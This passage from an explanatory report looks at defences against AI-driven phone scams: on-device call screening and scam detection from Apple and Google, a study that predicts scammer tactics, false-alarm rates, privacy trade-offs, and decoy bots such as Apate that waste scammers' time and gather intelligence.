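In a callback scheme like ATHR's, the victim places the call, so the victim's phone company would correctly sign it as coming from the victim. The recipient's phone company would have no reason to suspect the number. The US consent rule does not help either, because it restricts using an artificial voice to place calls but not to answer them.

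However, callback phishing needs a number that reaches the criminal and keeps working until victims read the message and call. Anyone who receives the message can report it, and if the phone company that supplied the number disconnects it, every copy of the message stops working. A caller who spoofs, by contrast, can display a different number on the next call.

The proposed US customer checks apply to companies that originate calls, so they might miss some of these numbers. A criminal who only wants to receive calls could look for a supplier that does not offer outgoing calls. The March proposal would be harder to avoid this way because it covers every company that receives numbers, whichever direction the calls go.

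## Detecting scams during the call, and decoy bots

An AI caller with a genuine rented number can pass phone networks' identity checks. The victim's phone can still ask an unknown caller questions before it rings, or warn the victim during the call.

### Screening unknown callers

Call Screening, which Apple (2025) added to the iPhone with iOS 26, asks unknown callers for their name and reason for calling before the phone rings, so the owner can decide whether to answer. According to Apple's *Manage unknown callers on iPhone*, it applies to numbers not in the owner's contacts and turns off for 24 hours after a call to emergency services. It works only in certain languages and regions. A forum thread, *Missing 'Call Screening' option in iPhone 16's Phone app* (2025), reproduces part of the list, which includes English in Australia, Canada, India and the United Kingdom.

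Google's Pixel phones have a similar feature, Call Screen. Google's *Screen your calls before you answer them* says the phone keeps a transcript of each screened call, saves audio only if the owner chooses, and does not add the transcript or audio to the owner's Google Account.

Screening should work well against recorded robocalls, which can't answer a question. A conversational agent can give a false name and a believable reason for calling, but screening still adds to the campaign's costs because the agent uses paid speech services even when no person answers. If 10,000 phones each questioned an agent for ten seconds, GPT-Live-1's voice layer would cost about $83. For a campaign that collects 100 records from those calls, that adds $0.83 per record, which is more than ViKing's cost per secret when it called people who had received no warning.

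### Warnings during the conversation

Google's Scam Detection analyses the conversation as it happens. If it detects a likely scam, the phone makes a sound, vibrates and shows a warning with a button to end the call. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* gives the example of a caller who demands gift cards to complete a delivery. PiunikaWeb (2024) also mentions abrupt demands for passwords.

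Google's help page *Use Scam Detection* lists the feature as available on Pixel 6 and later phones in the United States, and mostly on Pixel 9 and later in 11 other countries, including Britain, India and Japan. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* adds Samsung's Galaxy S26 series in the United States. The help page warns that the feature misses some scams and isn't fully accurate, but gives no error rate. In Google's early testing, Gemini Nano, the model on the Pixel 9, outperformed the smaller models on older phones, but that result doesn't show how many scams it catches.

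A correct warning may not be enough to stop someone. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reports in *Why human behaviour remains key to scam prevention* (2026) that 30% of scam victims suspected something was wrong but went ahead anyway.

Google has begun introducing a check for calls that appear to come from a saved contact, and it works without analysing what people say. If the expected confirmation signal is missing, the phone queries the contact's real phone to find out whether it is making a call, and displays a warning if it is not. This could expose a caller who spoofs a sister's number and clones her voice, however good the clone is. It does not help when a stranger calls from an unfamiliar number and claims to be from a bank.

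Apple's feature looks for signs that someone is coaching the phone's owner through an action in an app, such as sending money or changing account details. *Meet Trust Insights* explains that the feature uses the timing and pattern of a person's actions and basic sensor data, but not the content of messages, mail or photos. The app receives a rating of "unknown", "medium" or "high" and can respond with a warning or a delay.

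Apple tells developers never to treat "unknown" as low risk. But a code example in its technical documentation, *Trust Insights*, skips an extra check when the result is "unknown", so a developer who copied it would make that mistake.

| Feature | What it analyses | What leaves the phone | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Call Screening | The caller's stated name and reason | Apple describes it as on-device | iOS 26, some languages and regions |
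| Google Scam Detection | The live conversation | No audio or transcript | Pixels in 12 countries, Galaxy S26 in the US |
| Google's contact check | Signals from the contact's phone | A query to that phone | Android 12 or later, Pixels first |
| Apple Trust Insights | Behaviour while using an app | A single output value | iOS 27, in apps that adopt it |

Trust Insights could help when a caller talks someone through a login or a payment. It can't detect when a victim reads out her mother's maiden name, because that involves no action in an app.

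### Predicting where a scam call is going

A warning is most useful before the victim discloses anything. Lee and colleagues tested whether models could predict what a scammer would do next, using their 5,645 AI-written Chinese scam calls. They divided scammers' tactics into six stages:

- initial contact
- building trust
- psychological pressure
- information gathering
- financial exploitation
- evasion, such as isolating the victim from family or the police

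They did not use the first label, because the conversations start partway through a call. Claude and GPT-4o labelled every line and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.94. Two people who relabelled a sample agreed less with each other (0.69) and less still with the models (0.51 to 0.66), so the models may make some of the same mistakes.

After each of the scammer's lines, the tested models estimated the chance that the scammer would ask for information or money within the next few lines. The best results came mostly from a small Chinese language model trained on the dataset. When given one call that reached a demand for money and one that did not, it assigned the higher estimate to the first call 92% of the time, compared with 98% for information gathering.

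Only about 5% of the calls that gathered information went on to demand a payment, so the first personal question was a poor predictor of a payment demand. Lee and colleagues set the alarm to go off in at most 10% of calls that never demanded money. In the test set, 40 calls moved from gathering information to demanding payment, and the small model gave a warning at least one line before the demand in 28 of them (70%). Adding predicted stage labels raised this to 30 (75%).

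A version of GPT-4.1 mini trained on the same data behaved quite differently. It gave an early warning in 25 of the 27 calls that demanded money without first gathering information, but in only 7 of the 40 that gathered information first.

The 10% limit also allows many false alarms. The test set had 1,063 calls without a demand for money, so up to 106 of them could trigger a payment warning, compared with 67 calls that did contain a demand. These false alarms would matter little to the victims, who would be better off hanging up anyway because every call was a scam, but they would matter more to a bank that froze payments after each alarm.

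The measure of early warning depends on the labels, which allow only one tactic per line. In the first line of one of the paper's examples, a caller claims that a gang is holding the victim's son and demands a million yuan. That line is labeled "trust building", and the demand is labeled as starting on the next line. A model could therefore get credit for predicting a demand that the victim has already heard.

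### Why questions are harder to flag than demands

The models predicted information gathering more accurately than financial exploitation, but this does not mean such calls are easier to catch in practice. The dataset contains no honest calls, and 86% of its scam calls gather information, so a model that predicted information gathering for every call would be right most of the time.

In real calls, honest callers such as clinics and banks ask for the same personal details as scammers, but few ask for gift cards or tell customers to move savings to a "safe account". A demand for money also comes at a recognisable moment, while a caller can spread personal questions over several minutes and make each one sound routine.

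The lines that the dataset labels as information gathering are also more blatant than the label suggests. About 56% urge the victim to install a malicious app or visit a fake website, and only 42% ask for personal or financial details. A polite "lifestyle survey" would give a detector much less evidence of a scam. Scammers can also reword their requests to make detection less likely.

Lee and colleagues suggest that a demand for money could trigger a block on payments, and that information gathering could trigger a block on entering passwords or a warning about installing apps. But no block can stop a person from answering a question aloud, so the phone has to warn her in time and she has to believe the warning.

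### How rare scams produce false alarms

A phone company can also act before its customer hears anything. *Apate.ai use case* (2025), from the mobile industry trade body GSMA, describes a pilot in which the Australian phone company TPG Telecom diverted suspected scam calls to bots. It reports "98% scam traffic detection accuracy" but does not define accuracy. If accuracy meant the share of all calls classified correctly, and one call in 200 were a scam, a system that never flagged anything would be 99.5% accurate.

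The table shows what would happen in 100,000 calls if a detector caught 98% of scam calls and correctly passed 98% of honest ones. These percentages are assumptions, not TPG's measured rates.

| Share of calls that are scams | Scams caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 98 | 1,998 | 5% |
| 1 in 200 | 490 | 1,990 | 20% |
| 1 in 20 | 4,900 | 1,900 | 72% |

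If one call in 200 is a scam, four out of five of the detector's alarms are false, even though it classifies about 98% of calls correctly. A person who takes five honest calls a day would get a false alarm about every ten days, and might start ignoring the alarms. If one call in 1,000 is a scam, the detector would have to cut its false alarms from 2% of honest calls to about 0.1% for half of its alarms to be correct.

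The last row shows that a detector can improve the result by ignoring calls from saved contacts. Scams are probably much more common among calls from unknown numbers than among all calls, so a higher share of the alarms are correct with the same model. Google's Scam Detection does something similar by running only on calls that could be scams.

The right threshold also depends on what an alarm does. A mistaken vibration alert does little harm to an honest caller, but a wrongly diverted call could be from a hospital trying to reach a patient. In the TPG pilot, a recovery process restored wrongly diverted calls in under 20 seconds. GSMA does not say how many calls needed it.

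### Listening in on private calls

When Google previewed Scam Detection in May 2024, some people objected online to the idea of Google listening to their calls, PiunikaWeb reported. The concern is reasonable, because the software has to process an entire private call to find a scam.

Google's design addresses much of this concern. The feature is off by default, and Google (2024) says the phone does not store the audio or a transcript or send either to the company. Owners still have to trust that a later update won't change this. The other person on the call has not chosen the feature, but the phone beeps at the start and every few minutes to show that it is on. The beep also alerts scammers, but this does little harm if they hang up.

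Keeping the feature off by default preserves people's choice but leaves fewer of them protected. Those who trust callers most may be the least likely to look for a scam detector in their settings. Apple faces a related problem with Trust Insights, since a scammer could persuade a victim to turn it off. Apple may therefore impose a waiting period after someone turns it off. This slightly limits the owner's control, but seems justified.

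Analysing conversations on a phone company's computers would be harder to justify. It could protect people with old phones, but it would expose every customer's calls to a system that hackers could break into or a government could demand access to. TPG's pilot avoided most of this problem by diverting calls before customers answered, so the bots talked only with the callers.

Lee and colleagues propose a compromise in which the phone labels each line by its tactic and sends only the labels to an outside service. The labels would reveal that a caller had built trust and then asked for information, but not what anyone said. This makes detection much less accurate. On calls that only gathered information, the model given the full text warned early in 68% of cases, compared with 0.2% for one given only the predicted labels. A different model ranked calls much better from the labels alone, so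 the method may improve, but analysing the full text on the phone currently offers better protection without sending the conversation anywhere.

### Bots that answer scammers

Decoy bots pose as potential victims to waste scammers' time and learn about their methods. The Australian company Apate grew out of a scam call that its founder, Dali Kaafar, kept going for 44 minutes by pretending to fall for it. *AI bots waste 17 years of scammers' time* (Lacsina, October 2026) reports that Apate's bots have since held 2.5 million conversations and used up the equivalent of 17 years of scammers' time. In Britain, the phone company O2 introduced a similar bot in 2024, a chatty AI grandmother called Daisy.

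Apate's bots have different ages, accents and personalities, and they answer messages and emails as well as calls. A phone company diverts some of the calls to them, and others come to decoy numbers that exist only to attract scammers.

The average conversation lasts about 3.6 minutes, far less than Kaafar's. In TPG's pilot, more than 280,000 diverted calls lasted just over 100 days in total, an average of about 31 seconds each, although one lasted 54 minutes. Most callers apparently gave up almost at once, perhaps because they recognised a bot or because the person who answered seemed unpromising.

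Seventeen years is also less time than it sounds. It is about 149,000 hours, which staff at the 1,794 workstations that Ukrainian police seized from fraudulent call centres could have worked in two working weeks. Some of Apate's conversations were by text, and a scammer who handles dozens of chats at once loses little time to any one of them.

The information that decoy bots collect may be more valuable than the scammers' time they waste. A scammer who wants money eventually has to name a bank account, a cryptocurrency wallet or a website, and Apate passes these details to banks and phone companies. *澳洲公司派AI“卧底”主动被骗* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 紫牛新闻, reports that Apate has collected more than 250,000 pieces of intelligence, or about one for every ten conversations. It also reports that an unnamed Australian bank disrupted 22 scam operations using bots that place calls themselves.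 The outlet notes that Apate supplied the figures and that no full independent audit has appeared.

### Do decoys reduce the number of victims?

None of these figures is a count of victims. GSMA credits the TPG pilot with preventing more than $7.6 million in losses, or about $27 per diverted call, but this estimate is based on a government agency's method and doesn't compare these customers with others who had no such protection. Customers were safe as soon as TPG diverted the call, and ordinary blocking would have protected them without a bot. A decoy has the added benefit that the scammer may not realise the phone company has detected the number.

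Commonwealth Bank, which uses Apate's bots, has reported a 76% fall in customers' scam losses. 张, in *假扮受害者”“以骗制骗”！把“反诈”做成一门生意，这家“奇葩”公司把骗子整不会了*, points out that the bank introduced several other protections over the same period. Most of the fall also probably happened before the bots were working at scale, which makes them an even less likely explanation. The fall runs from a peak in the first half of the 2023 financial year to the second half of the 2025 financial year, which ended in June 2025, and CommBank (2025) announced its expanded bot network that month, after a pilot.

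The bank says its bots have had more than 350,000 interactions with scammers and that it uses the information to block further attempts. It could measure the benefit more directly by counting the payments it stopped only because a bot had already learned the recipient's account number. That count would miss people the scammers never had time to call, but it would be much better evidence than hours of conversation.

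### When the caller is also a machine

Kaafar's idea was that a decoy keeps a human scammer from talking to anyone else, but an AI operation can start another conversation at the same moment. At GPT-Live-1's price, an average Apate conversation would cost the scammer about $0.18 in speech services, and a 54-minute call only $2.70. The defender also pays for a bot, so neither side gains much by prolonging the call.

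Decoys could still tie up an operation with a limited number of lines. CallFlow's software defaults to 30, and 30 bots that stayed on the line could fill them all until the operator added more or set the agent to hang up sooner. Decoys may be more effective against callback phishing, because bots could call the criminal's number repeatedly. Each call would make the operator pay for speech and leave fewer lines for real victims.

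An AI agent that only harvests data would also reveal less to a decoy bot than a scammer who wants money would. It has no reason to name a bank account, so the decoy might record only the phone number, the false identity and the questions asked.

Thousands of decoy bots could do more damage by giving believable but false birthdays and maiden names, which would contaminate the harvester's records. A bank could also give each bot a unique set of invented details and watch for anyone who later tried to use them. That would link an attempted fraud to a particular call, even months later.
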